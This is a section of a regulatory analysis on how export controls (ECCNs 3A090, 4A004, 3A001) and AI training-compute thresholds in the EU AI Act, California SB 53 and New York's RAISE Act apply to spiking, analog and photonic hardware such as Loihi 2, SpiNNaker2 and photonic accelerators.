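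Intel also says that Hala Point supports up to 20,000 trillion operations per second on conventional neural networks. But 380 trillion MACs are only 760 trillion operations, so the claimed speed is 26 times what the synapses can deliver. The difference almost certainly comes from counting skipped operations. Intel measured the machine's energy efficiency on a network with nine-tenths of its weights removed and about 10% of its neurons active. A conventional chip that skipped nothing would perform 100 MACs for each one that Hala Point performed. The input was random noise, so the test doesn't show that such a sparse network would give useful answers.

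If the claimed speed comes from the same kind of network, the machine was performing about 100 trillion synaptic operations per second, roughly a quarter of its peak. The claimed speed works out to 17.4 TOPS per chip, or a TPP of 139 at 8 bits. An official could start from that number, because the notes to 3A090 use the highest value the manufacturer claims. Intel could then cite the dense-matrix rule to bring the TPP back down to 5.3.

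Both figures are far below 1,600. Under 3A991.p, however, the same chip performs either 0.66 or 17.4 TOPS, and the threshold is 8.

Intel separately reports 240 trillion neuron operations per second, or 0.21 trillion per chip, but doesn't say how much arithmetic each one involves. If each includes one 16-bit MAC, neuron operations add 6.7 to a chip's TPP, more than all its synaptic operations do.

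### Chips that also have ordinary multipliers

Each of SpiNNaker2's 152 processors has an array of 64 MAC units for 8-bit numbers. At 300 million cycles per second, they can complete 2.92 trillion MACs per second, or 5.84 TOPS, so their TPP is 46.7. Scholze and colleagues measured up to 4.56 TOPS, but the rule uses the theoretical peak. Two neighbouring units can combine to accept a 16-bit input at half the speed, which leaves the TPP unchanged.

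The same chip handles about 1.8 billion synaptic events per second, which would add 0.03 to the TPP at 8 bits. This rate assumes a particular pattern of connections, 1,024 neurons per processor and one-millisecond steps, so it is not a theoretical peak, and better software might raise it. But the MAC arrays contribute about 1,600 times as much to the TPP, so an exporter can calculate a reliable total without deciding what a synaptic event is.

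The ARM processors would add about 3 if each completed one 32-bit MAC per cycle. Synaptic events should then not be counted again, because they run on the same processors. The MAC arrays can also do spiking work, as *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (2021) reports for a prototype. An exporter would have difficulty arguing that an operation is only an addition if a multiplier performs it.

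| | Loihi 2, one chip | Hala Point, all 1,152 chips | SpiNNaker2, one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 1 million | 1.15 billion | over 150,000 |
| Synaptic operations per second | 0.33 trillion | 380 trillion | 0.0018 trillion |
| TPP with each as an 8-bit MAC | 5.3 | 6,080 | 0.03 |
| Stated TOPS | 17.4 (Hala Point's total divided by 1,152) | 20,000 | 5.84, MAC arrays only |
| TPP from the stated TOPS at 8 bits | 139 | 160,000 | 46.7 |

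The totals for Hala Point are only for comparison, because 3A090 applies to each chip separately. If every synaptic operation is counted as a MAC, the whole machine has a TPP not much higher than the 4,800 that brings a single chip under the entry. The Technical University of Dresden has installed a much larger SpiNNaker2 machine with 35,000 chips. The chips' MAC arrays have a combined TPP of 1.6 million, equal to 340 chips at 4,800, but no single SpiNNaker2 chip comes close to that threshold. An exporter of either machine would still have to check 4A004, which names "neural computers".

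SpiNNaker2 is also below the 8 TOPS threshold in 3A991.p. But it probably still falls under 3A991, whatever its MAC rate, because another paragraph covers microprocessors and microcontrollers with a clock above 25 megahertz, and the chip's processors run at up to 300 megahertz.

How synaptic operations are counted could change whether a chip is controlled if its ordinary multipliers already bring it close to a threshold. For example, a data-centre chip might have 200 mm² of non-planar logic, MAC units with a TPP of 1,500, and separate spiking circuits that perform 1 trillion synaptic operations per second on 8-bit weights. Its total TPP is 1,500 if those operations count as additions and 1,516 if they count as one-bit MACs, and either way the chip is outside 3A090. If the chip is instead credited with every operation a dense network would perform, and only 5% of them are actually carried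 out, the total is 1,820 and the chip falls under 3A090.a.

Such cases will be rare if hybrid networks keep doing most of their computation with ordinary arithmetic. The hybrid object-detection network that Yik and colleagues tested performed 37.6 billion MACs per run and only 0.56 billion one-bit additions. Some brain-inspired chips have dropped spikes. Scholze and colleagues list IBM's NorthPole, which uses ordinary multipliers, at 200 TOPS for 8-bit integers. That gives it a TPP of 1,600, and a data-centre chip with that TPP is outside 3A090 only if it has more than 500 mm² of non-planar logic.

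### Comparing spiking and conventional chips

TPP is a poor guide to how a spiking chip performs against a GPU. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992, about 107 times that of SpiNNaker2. Scholze and colleagues compare the two chips running a language model that was designed to exchange few events and processed one input at a time. SpiNNaker2 took eight times as long as the A100 and used about an eighteenth of the energy.

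The gap was far larger on a conventional matrix multiplication, which took 24.5 milliseconds on SpiNNaker2 and 0.034 on the A100, a ratio of about 720. SpiNNaker2 was running at half its top clock speed, which lowers its TPP to 23, but the A100 is still only 214 times as powerful by the US formula. SpiNNaker2 spent most of the extra time moving data to and from external memory.

Yik and colleagues compare finished hardware on whole tasks instead of counting operations. Each developer may use a different network, because many spiking chips work well only with algorithms designed for them. The benchmark records answer quality, running time and energy use. The time and energy figures include converting ordinary data into events, which can be a large part of the work.

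One task is to identify whether a one-second sound recording comes from an airport, a street, a bus or a park. In another, each machine gets the same fixed time to solve an optimisation problem, and the benchmark compares the quality of its solution with that of the best one known. These results can help a buyer choose between a spiking chip and a conventional one, but they don't give an exporter a MAC rate. The benchmark's count of synaptic operations doesn't give one either, because it measures the work in one run of a network, not the chip's maximum speed. The counting method also assumes digital hardware that works in time steps, so makers of mixed-signal spiking chips don't yet have an agreed way to count synaptic operations.

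## Optical, neural and systolic array computers on the Wassenaar list

ECCN 4A004 controls optical, neural and systolic array computers whatever their speed, so an exporter can apply it without counting operations or finding a bit length. It can therefore matter more than 3A090 for small photonic and spiking machines. Lightmatter's photonic processor, for example, has a TPP of about 1,048. Under 3A991.p, its exporter could ship it to most customers in China without a licence. If the processor counted as an optical computer, or as a part made for one, every sale to China would need a licence.

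### Where the entry came from

The US entry copies item 4.A.4 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. *Computers*, a section of the December 1998 list, already includes "systolic array computers", "neural computers" and "optical computers", along with equipment and components specially designed for them. The item may well be older, because Wassenaar replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee that kept similar lists.

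In 1998 the members already had a speed measure for digital computers, called composite theoretical performance. It multiplied a computer's calculating rate by a factor for the length of its numbers, which was one third plus 1/96 for each bit. The factor is 0.42 for 8-bit numbers and 0.5 for 16-bit ones, so counting numbers of disputed length as 16-bit rather than 8-bit would have raised the result by only 20%, whereas it doubles a chip's TPP.

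Some of the 1998 notes resemble those of 3A090. Exporters had to use the length of the longest number when an operation combined numbers of different lengths, and to accept what a manufacturer claimed "in a manual or brochure". This wording supports the view that "annual or brochure" in 3A090 is a misprint. But the members didn't use the measure for neural, optical or systolic array computers, which they listed by name alone.

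In 2001, *Category 4* of the US list covered the same three kinds of computer in 4A004 as it does today, with the same national security control and the same $5,000 exception for low-value shipments. In 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the three definitions from its general glossary into the entry because no other entry used them, according to its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018). Over the same years, BIS repeatedly raised the thresholds for digital computers and replaced the performance measure behind them. A descriptive entry has no number that goes out of date, so regulators have less reason to revisit it, even when engineers start using its words differently.

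### What happened to hybrid computers

Hybrid computers, which process data in both analog and digital form, once had their own entry. It was 4.A.2 on the 1998 Wassenaar list and 4A002 on the 2001 US list. A hybrid computer fell under it by containing a controlled digital computer, or by having analog-to-digital converters with all of these features:

- at least 32 channels
- a resolution of at least 14 bits plus a sign bit
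- at least 200,000 conversions per second.

The US list no longer has a 4A002. In its August 2026 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the converter test in 4A994.k, which it controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Another entry, 4A101, covers analog computers designed for use in missiles if they are ruggedised, radiation-hardened or rated for extreme temperatures. Hybrid computers specially designed for modelling missiles fall under the State Department's arms export rules.

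The resolution requirement in paragraph 4A994.k excludes most analog in-memory computing hardware. The hypothetical array discussed earlier, with 256 outputs and ten million updates per second, has eight times the required channels and 50 times the required speed. It would still need 14-bit converters with a sign bit to be covered, whereas IBM's HERMES chip uses 12-bit ones. Designers of AI accelerators avoid such high resolution to save energy.

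A server full of analog accelerators is more likely to fall under 4A994.l. That paragraph covers digital, hybrid and analog computers containing a chip that meets 3A991.p, whose threshold is 8 TOPS.

### Systolic array computers

A systolic array is a grid of simple cells that pass data to their neighbours at each tick of a clock. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) multiply matrices this way. To calculate the first output of the small layer from the introduction, three cells hold the weights 4, 5 and 1:

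1. The first cell multiplies the input 2 by 4 and passes on 8.
2. The second cell multiplies 0 by 5, adds the product to the 8 it received, and passes on 8.
3. The third cell multiplies 3 by 1 and adds the product, which gives 11.

Engineers would call a TPU's matrix unit a systolic array, but the definition in 4A004.a is much narrower. It requires the flow and modification of data to be "dynamically controllable at the logic gate level by the user". A logic gate is a tiny circuit that typically takes one or two bits and outputs one. A TPU's user chooses the weights and inputs but can't change what a gate does or where its output goes, because the manufacturer has fixed the wiring.

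A TPU is therefore outside 4A004.a, despite its systolic multiplier. 4A004 puts 'systolic array computers' in single quotation marks, which means that this definition applies rather than the engineering one. Fast TPUs fall under 3A090, which lists TPUs among its examples.

A computer built from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) fits the definition better. The user of an FPGA decides how its many small logic blocks connect and what each one calculates, and some FPGAs can change part of this layout while running. The exporter could argue that most users load one layout and keep it, so the control isn't "dynamic". Paragraph 3A001.a.7 separately covers large FPGAs, meaning those with more than 700 digital inputs and outputs or very fast data links.

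Analog and photonic multipliers have no logic gates, so 4A004.a doesn't cover them. The user steers light through each device in an interferometer mesh, but the devices mix continuously varying beams rather than combining bits.

### Neural computers

BIS defines a neural computer as a device designed or adapted to "mimic the behavior" of one or more neurons. It then uses "i.e." to specify that such a device is distinguished by its "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between many components, "based on previous data". A brain-inspired design without that capability therefore doesn't meet the definition.

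The neuron in the earlier example had three connections with weights of 4, 5 and 1. Suppose the chip adds 1 to the weight of each connection that delivered an event shortly before the neuron fired. All three did, so the weights become 5, 6 and 2. The hardware has now changed its weights based on previous data. To change the number of connections as well, it could delete any connection whose weight falls to 0.

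A chip that only runs trained networks does none of this, so it is outside 4A004.b, whether it is analog, photonic or spiking. Its users train the network on another computer and then write the finished weights into the chip, as IBM's researchers did with HERMES. An official could argue that such a chip qualifies because it can store new weights, and those weights come from training data, which is "previous data". But under that reading, every GPU and almost anything else with rewritable memory would also be a neural computer.

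Intel's Loihi 2 is a stronger candidate because its circuits can adjust weights while a network runs. The dispute would be about the word "numbers". An official could argue that reducing a weight to 0 removes a connection and raising it from 0 creates one. The exporter could reply that the connection still has a place in the chip's memory, and that the definition requires changes to both weights and numbers. The official would have the better case if the chip stopped processing connections with a weight of 0.

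SpiNNaker2 probably falls outside the list's definition of a neural computer, even though its designers meant it to imitate neurons and one group has trained a spiking network on it. Ordinary programs on the chip's ARM processors change the network's weights. If running such a program counted as a "hardware capability", a GPU would qualify too.

The definition covers "computational devices", so a chip can qualify without being a complete computer. It sets no minimum size. If Fraunhofer's 1,024-neuron chip could adjust its own connections, it would need the same licence for export to China as a machine with a billion neurons. A manufacturer could avoid the entry by leaving out the learning circuits, and the chip would run trained networks just as fast.

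### Optical computers

Under 4A004.c, an optical computer must "use light to represent data" and have "computational logic elements" based on "directly coupled optical devices". The clearest case would be a machine in which light from one optical switch operates the next, with no electronics between them.

Current photonic accelerators normally convert optical signals back to electronic ones after each layer of a neural network, so that digital circuits can do the remaining steps, such as replacing negative values with 0.

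An exporter would point out that electronics connect one multiplication to the next, so the coupling isn't direct, and could add that a "logic element" performs a logical operation on bits, as a gate does, whereas a photonic multiplier only scales and adds. An official could answer that the definition applies to the elements that compute, so the steps before and after them are irrelevant.

The official's argument is stronger for an interferometer mesh than for a modulator array. In a 5 × 5 mesh like the one tested for Meteor-1, light passes directly from one interferometer to another through a network of ten. In a modulator array, the light meets one weight and then a detector, so there is hardly any chain of computing devices to couple. 4A004.c probably does not cover a modulator array, and it may or may not cover a mesh, depending on what "logic" means. It would almost certainly cover a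 chip that kept its data in light through several layers and used optical devices for the steps between them.

Unlike 3A090, this entry doesn't require an integrated circuit, so it could cover the open-air optics in Lumai's servers. But those servers return to electronics between matrix calculations, which probably puts them outside the entry for the same reason as a modulator array. The optical path is more direct in ACCEL, the Chinese vision processor, where light passes from one patterned plate to the next before reaching a detector. The exporter would argue that the plates perform no logic. A plate sold on its own could fall under 4A004 only as a component specially designed for a machine that qualifies.

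| Hardware | Likely result under 4A004 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| TPU server | outside | the user can't control individual gates |
| Inference-only analog chip | outside | the hardware doesn't change its own weights |
| Loihi 2, including Hala Point | possibly 4A004.b | circuits that learn |
| SpiNNaker2 machine | probably outside | software does the learning |
| Modulator array, Lumai server | probably outside | electronics between multiplications |
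| Interferometer mesh | uncertain, 4A004.c | directly coupled devices, but perhaps no "logic" |
| All-optical network with several layers | 4A004.c | light carries data from layer to layer |

An optical transceiver is outside even though it represents data with light, because it doesn't compute.

### Paragraph .z and the return of TPP

In October 2022, BIS extended its AI chip controls to any other item on the list that met the performance parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. Exporters had to work out which entries this affected. According to the Federal Register, BIS replaced this general wording in 2023 with specific .z paragraphs in nine entries, including 4A004.

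Paragraph 4A004.z covers a systolic array, neural or optical computer that also meets the parameters in 4A090. 4A090 refers to computers containing an integrated circuit that "meets or exceeds the limits in 3A090" and has no measure of its own, so the exporter must still calculate the TPP and performance density of each chip.

An all-optical computer for data centres might have a main chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second. If the chip is wholly planar and includes a small digital processor, that is enough to bring it within 3A090 on the broad reading.

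| Bit length of the light | TPP, ignoring the small processor | Classification of the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,400 | 4A004.z.1 |
| 8 | 3,200, with no defined density | probably 4A004.c alone |
| 4 | 1,600, with no defined density | probably 4A004.c alone |

The bit length matters less here than for a chip that only 3A090 could cover. A sale to China needs a licence in all three cases, but the stricter AI chip policy also applies in the first.

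If the chip had no digital processing unit, 3A090 wouldn't apply to it on the narrow or broad reading. An official might still try to use 4A004.z, because 4A090 refers only to the "limits" in 3A090. The official could argue that a limit is a number such as 4,800, and that "digital processing units" only describes the chip. A note to 3A090 offers some support, since it bases the .z classifications on containing a chip that meets the parameters of 3A090 or on "otherwise" meeting those parameters. This interpretation would also explain why BIS included analog computers in its note to 4A090.

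The exporter answers that BIS set those limits only for chips with a digital processing unit, so other chips can't meet them. That is the more natural reading, but the official's reading relies on the rule's wording, which makes it more credible than an appeal to the control's purpose.

The 4A004.z test applies to each chip separately. Hala Point's chips together pass the 4,800 threshold if each synaptic operation counts as an 8-bit MAC, but no single chip comes close, so the machine would stay out of 4A004.z even if it were a neural computer. The optics in a Lumai server aren't on an integrated circuit in any ordinary sense, so they can't trigger 4A004.z however fast they are. If BIS decided that such a server was an optical computer, it would control a million-TOPS machine no more strictly than a slow laboratory model, unless a digital chip in the faster machine met 3A090.

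A chip that qualifies for the data-centre exemption in 3A090 is also left out of the 4A004.z calculation. The exemption does not affect paragraphs a to c of 4A004, so a small learning chip for a laptop could fall outside both 3A090 and 4A004.z and still need a licence as a neural computer.

### Circuits and converters in 3A001

The electronics entry 3A001 covers some parts inside these machines, and a few of its paragraphs could apply to a complete accelerator chip.

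Paragraph 3A001.a.9 once listed neural network integrated circuits, and BIS still had them on its list in April 2008. The paragraph is now empty and marked "Reserved". If BIS had kept the old wording without a threshold, it could now cover the circuits that recognise faces and speech in ordinary phones.

Paragraph 3A001.a.6 covers electro-optical and optical integrated circuits that are designed for "signal processing" and contain at least one internal laser diode, at least one internal light detector, and optical waveguides (channels that guide light). There is no speed threshold.

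Many photonic accelerators would not meet the internal-laser criterion because silicon emits light poorly, so designers often supply light from a separate laser. If the manufacturer bonds a laser die into the same package, an official could call that laser internal, since an optical integrated circuit can be a hybrid of several chips. The exporter would then have to argue that running a neural network isn't signal processing. That would be difficult for a chip that filters images or radio signals, because the regulations' glossary gives filtering and convolution as examples of signal processing.

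A Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies. Paragraph 3A001.a.12 controls "Fast Fourier Transform" processors that can transform a signal of N points in less than N × log₂N ÷ 20,480 milliseconds, which is half a millisecond for 1,024 points. Q.ANT has promoted its photonic technology for Fourier transforms, so the paragraph could matter to photonic chips. An official could time such a chip without counting the operations the light performs. But the "fast" transform is a particular digital algorithm, and the exporter could argue that a chip that gets the same answer by optical interference isn't running it.

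**Converters.** BIS controls analog-to-digital converters by resolution and speed, and the limits depend on whether the chip also stores or processes the data:

| Resolution | Converter chip, 3A001.a.5 (million samples per second) | Chip that also stores or processes data, 3A001.a.14 (million samples per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 bits | above 1,300 | above 1,300 |
| 10 or 11 bits | above 600 | above 1,000 |
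| 12 or 13 bits | above 400 | above 1,000 |
| 14 or 15 bits | above 250 | above 400 |
| 16 bits or more | above 65 | above 180 |

A 10-bit converter that takes 800 million samples per second exceeds the limit if it is a separate chip, but not if it is part of an accelerator. Neither paragraph covers converters below 8 bits at any speed, which benefits designers who can accept 6-bit results.

Analog in-memory chips usually stay well below these limits because they use many slow converters. The array with 256 outputs and ten million updates per second produces 2.56 billion results per second in total. But exporters add the channels' rates together only if the converters are interleaved, meaning they take turns sampling the same signal. The array's converters are therefore rated at ten million results per second, far below even the strictest limit.

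Photonic chips are more likely to exceed the limits, because they have fewer outputs and read them faster. The system that Meyer and colleagues built reads its outputs so fast that even an 8-bit converter at that speed is controlled. Its electronics supply the inputs at four billion samples per second, and a digital-to-analog converter at that speed is controlled if it has 10 bits or more.

A finished accelerator card could also fall under 3A002.h, which covers electronic assemblies that convert signals above similar limits and then output, store or process the data. BIS gives examples such as data acquisition cards, and an exporter would argue that an AI accelerator is a different kind of product. But a photonic card with a fast 8-bit converter meets the literal conditions.

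**Extreme temperatures.** Paragraph 3A001.a.2 covers several types of chip rated to work above 125 °C, below −55 °C or across the whole range between. One type is non-volatile memory, which keeps its data without power, as do analog arrays made of flash or phase-change cells. If BIS considers an in-memory accelerator for aircraft to be a memory, the accelerator could need a licence because of its temperature rating, whatever its TPP. Chips designed for civilian cars and trains are exempt.

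A chip that is permanently programmed or designed for a specific function in other equipment often takes the control status of that equipment. The exporter of a converter made specifically for a photonic accelerator may therefore have to classify the accelerator first.

### Licence consequences

BIS controls the basic paragraphs of 4A004 for national security reasons. Exporters need a licence to send these items to China but not to most close US allies. Within 4A004, the stricter rules for AI chips apply only to 4A004.z.

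| Entry | $5,000 low-value exception | GBS, an exception for a group of countries that excludes China | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A004.a to .c | yes | no | licence |
| 3A001.a.5, a.6, a.12 and a.14 | yes, with some military exceptions | yes, with some military exceptions | licence |
| 3A090.a and 4A004.z.1 | no | no | licence, usually with a presumption of denial |
| 3A991.p, 4A994.k and 4A994.l | not normally needed | not normally needed | usually no licence |

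The low-value exception also excludes China. For a slow machine, the largest difference in controls is between 4A004 and the lightly controlled entries in the last row. The photonic array that Meyer and colleagues built has a TPP of 0.43 at 8 bits, which would have to be more than 11,000 times as high to reach the main threshold in 3A090. If BIS classified a machine with that TPP as an optical computer, a laboratory would still need a licence to send it to China.

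The August 2026 text includes a worldwide licence requirement for 4A004.z.1. The requirement dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the agency never enforced.

Wassenaar controls also cover software and technical knowledge for making the listed computers. A company could therefore need a licence just to send a Chinese partner the design files for a neural computer. Published information and basic scientific research are generally exempt, as Global Affairs Canada's *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2025) confirms for the Canadian version.

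### Other countries and the state of Wassenaar

The EU and Britain also use the code 4A004, with the same three definitions. Britain still applies an amended version of the dual-use regulation it inherited from the EU, according to the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025). The EU has since replaced its own version with a regulation that leaves licence decisions to national authorities, which consider sanctions, foreign policy, human rights, the intended use and the risk that a buyer will pass the goods on. The US added the .z paragraph to the Wassenaar item, so the basic entry matters relatively more in Europe.

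Canada applies its dual-use controls to all destinations except the United States, unless an entry specifies otherwise. A Canadian company could therefore need a permit to send an optical computer to Germany, while a US company generally wouldn't. Hong Kong isn't a Wassenaar member, but its Trade and Industry Department uses the same wording as 3A001 for several kinds of chip, including converters and optical circuits designed for signal processing.

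No change to the three definitions in 4.A.4 had reached the US list by August 2026. Wassenaar may still have agreed to one at the end of 2025, because BIS has sometimes taken ten months or more to adopt its decisions. Changing the item is hard because Wassenaar changes its lists only by consensus, and its 42 members in 2018 included Russia.

Some members have started coordinating controls without waiting for that consensus. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology that matched those of several partner countries. The relevant multilateral group hadn't yet listed these items, and the United States promised to try to get them added. Two years later, quantum computers were still in a separate US entry, 4A906.

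The entry for quantum computers shows how regulators can write a threshold for an unfamiliar kind of computer. The threshold combines the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, with their error rate. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits is covered only if its error rate is 0.01% or lower, while one with 2,000 or more is covered at any error rate. BIS added a note about photonic quantum computers, which create their qubits out of light as they run and may contain none when switched off. It has written no such note for photonic chips that do ordinary arithmetic, so their exporters must still rely on a definition built around "logic elements".

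## Counting non-digital computation toward training-compute thresholds

Several laws apply to AI models rather than chips and identify the most powerful models mainly by how many arithmetic operations went into training them. Models trained with more computation are usually more capable, and a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The count doesn't depend on TPP or the phrase "digital processing unit", but a developer that trained a model on analog, photonic or spiking hardware would still have to decide what counts as an operation.

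### The thresholds and their wording

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if the computation used to train it, "measured in floating point operations", exceeds 10^25. The Act classes such a model as having systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission and make the model safe and secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A smaller number, 10^23, helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

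Article 3 of the Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes these numbers as a subset of the real numbers, typically represented on computers by an integer and an exponent. In decimal terms, a computer would store 1,200 as 12 with an exponent of 2.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (text from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of these models must publish a report on each new one and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

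New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The legislature first passed a version that referred to "computational operations" and also required a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The earlier phrase would have been easier to apply to photonic hardware, although Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) says it means integer or floating-point operations.

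President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, about the combined peak of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

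The other federal threshold was in ECCN 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), in Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS sent the White House a final rule in February 2026 that was expected to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but took the draft back in March. BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November.

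| Text | Threshold | What it counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | above 10^25 | floating-point operations | enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | above 10^26 | integer or floating-point operations | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | above 10^26 | integer or floating-point operations | starts 1 January 2027 |
| 2023 executive order | above 10^26 | integer or floating-point operations | revoked in January 2025 |
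| ECCN 4E091 | 10^26 or more | mathematical operations | never enforced, rule withdrawn in November 2026 |

### Whether an analog multiplication counts

Suppose a company trains a model on photonic machines using 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Light performs 97.5% of them, the minimum share that Meyer and colleagues reported when their photonic array ran trained networks. The model is above the EU threshold of 10^25 if every operation counts, but if only the digital operations count, the total is 3 × 10^23, or 3% of the threshold.

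On a literal reading of the California and New York laws, the company can argue for the lower number. The laws count integer and floating-point operations, and an analog multiplication is neither. A photonic multiplier, for example, scales the strength of a light beam instead of calculating with digital numbers.

A literal reading may not exclude analog computation, because many analog arrays, such as those in IBM's HERMES chip, receive and return digital numbers. A regulator could say that such an array performs an integer multiplication by analog means. The EU definition only requires an operation "involving" floating-point numbers, which could cover a multiplication whose inputs and outputs are in that format. A company couldn't exclude the operation merely because noise makes the result differ from the true product, since digital floating-point arithmetic also rounds its results.

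A regulator can also treat floating-point operations as a unit of measurement. A photonic machine's computation could then equal 10^25 floating-point operations, just as an electric motor's power can be given in horsepower. The EU text supports this view because it refers to an amount of computation "measured in" floating-point operations and doesn't require the computation to consist of them. California's phrase, "a quantity of computing power", allows the same argument a little less clearly.

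Interpreting the thresholds by their purpose gives a simpler answer. Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. If two machines produce the same weights from the same data, the resulting models are equally capable and equally risky, so the threshold should treat them alike. In the EU, both this purpose and the words "measured in" support counting analog training, so it very probably counts. It probably counts in California and New York too, but a developer there would have a better argument against it.

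Digital chips that train with integers raise a smaller version of the same problem. California's wording includes integer operations, but the EU's mentions only floating-point operations. The European Commission (2025) tells providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", but doesn't mention integers. If the unit-of-measurement argument is right, integer operations count in the EU as well.

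The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided these difficulties in 4E091 by defining operations as the mathematical operations used in training, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". An analog multiplication would have counted under any reading of that definition.

But for weights produced outside the United States, 4E091 depended on the type of hardware. BIS claimed jurisdiction over those weights only if the computing facility, or a major component of it, was subject to US export rules and fell under 3A090 or one of several related entries. A company that trained a model in Germany on wholly planar photonic accelerators outside all of those entries would have escaped that part of the control, however many operations the training took.

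### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can calculate the operations from the model or from the hardware. The European Commission accepts either, or any other method, if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

Counting from the model starts with what training does to each weight. The small layer from the introduction has six weights:

1. The forward pass, which calculates the outputs, takes one MAC per weight. That is 6 MACs, or 12 operations.
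2. The backward pass works out how the error depends on each weight and on each input. That takes two MACs per weight, so 12 MACs, or 24 operations.
3. One training example therefore takes 36 operations, or six for each weight.

For a large language model, total training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are mostly weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments in the training data. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens has a total of 7.5 × 10^22. The calculation is the same whether the arithmetic happens in a GPU, a memory array or a sheet of glass.

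The hardware-based method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak operations per second, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve. For one model, the Commission estimates about 6.5 × 10^23 operations from 370,000 H100 chip-hours, a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%.

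Uncertainty about a chip's peak operation rate carries over into this estimate. If a provider trained a model on circuits like the one tested for Meteor-1 and calculated the training compute from the announced speed and an assumed utilisation of 50%, its total would be about ten times too high.

Measuring utilisation doesn't solve the problem. Utilisation is the achieved rate divided by the peak rate, so multiplying it by the peak rate gives the achieved rate. To find the achieved rate, the provider still has to count the operations the hardware performed, which was the original difficulty.

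The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. This avoids one difficulty with TPP, because nobody has to decide how many bits a light beam carries.

The two methods can disagree when analog hardware repeats a calculation. Suppose the photonic machines in the earlier example perform every multiplication four times and average the results to reduce noise. Counting from the model still gives 1.2 × 10^25, but counting every pass through the hardware gives 4.8 × 10^25. The two results can't both be accurate to within 30%.

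The lower number is easier to defend. The Commission lets providers exclude "recomputation of activations to save memory", a common technique in which GPUs calculate some intermediate results twice because they lack the memory to store them. Averaging four noisy passes is similar, since the extra work compensates for a hardware limitation and adds nothing to what the model learns from each example. The same reasoning would apply to an array that splits one precise multiplication into many imprecise ones.

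### A training run counted by events

On a spiking processor, the training total depends on whether skipped operations count. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25

If the company counts every possible operation, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. If only 5% of the inputs are active at a time, and the company counts only the operations that events trigger, the total falls to 6 × 10^23, far below the threshold.

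Counting from the hardware doesn't resolve the difference. The company might use 10,000 spiking accelerators for 28 days at 50% utilisation. If the maker counts events and rates each accelerator at 50 trillion operations per second, the total is 6 × 10^23 operations. If the maker instead advertises the equivalent speed on a conventional network, 1,000 trillion operations per second, the total is 1.2 × 10^25.

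The 5% figure is probably too generous to the company. Events can make the forward pass cheap, but the backward pass handles errors, which are ordinary numbers and may not be mostly zeros. The forward pass makes up a third of the total:

| What the company skips | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 × 10^25 | above |
| 95% of the forward pass | 8.2 × 10^24 | below |
| 95% of both passes | 6 × 10^23 | far below |

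Skipping work in the forward pass alone is enough to bring the estimate below the threshold. The second row is close enough to the threshold for the Commission's 30% margin to matter, because the true number could be as high as 1.07 × 10^25, but the margin is too small to cover a factor of 20.

The argument that a spiking chip performs only additions has much less effect on training-compute counts than on TPP, because the training thresholds count operations, not MACs. A MAC is two operations, so replacing it with a single addition halves the count at most.

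The company's best argument is that the AI Act refers to computation "used" for training, and the chips never performed the skipped operations. Developers already exclude skipped operations when they count compute for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their weights. A regulator could reply that these models skip the same operations on any chip, whereas the spiking model might take 20 times as many operations on a GPU. The developer could then put the model above or below the threshold by choosing which hardware to train it on.

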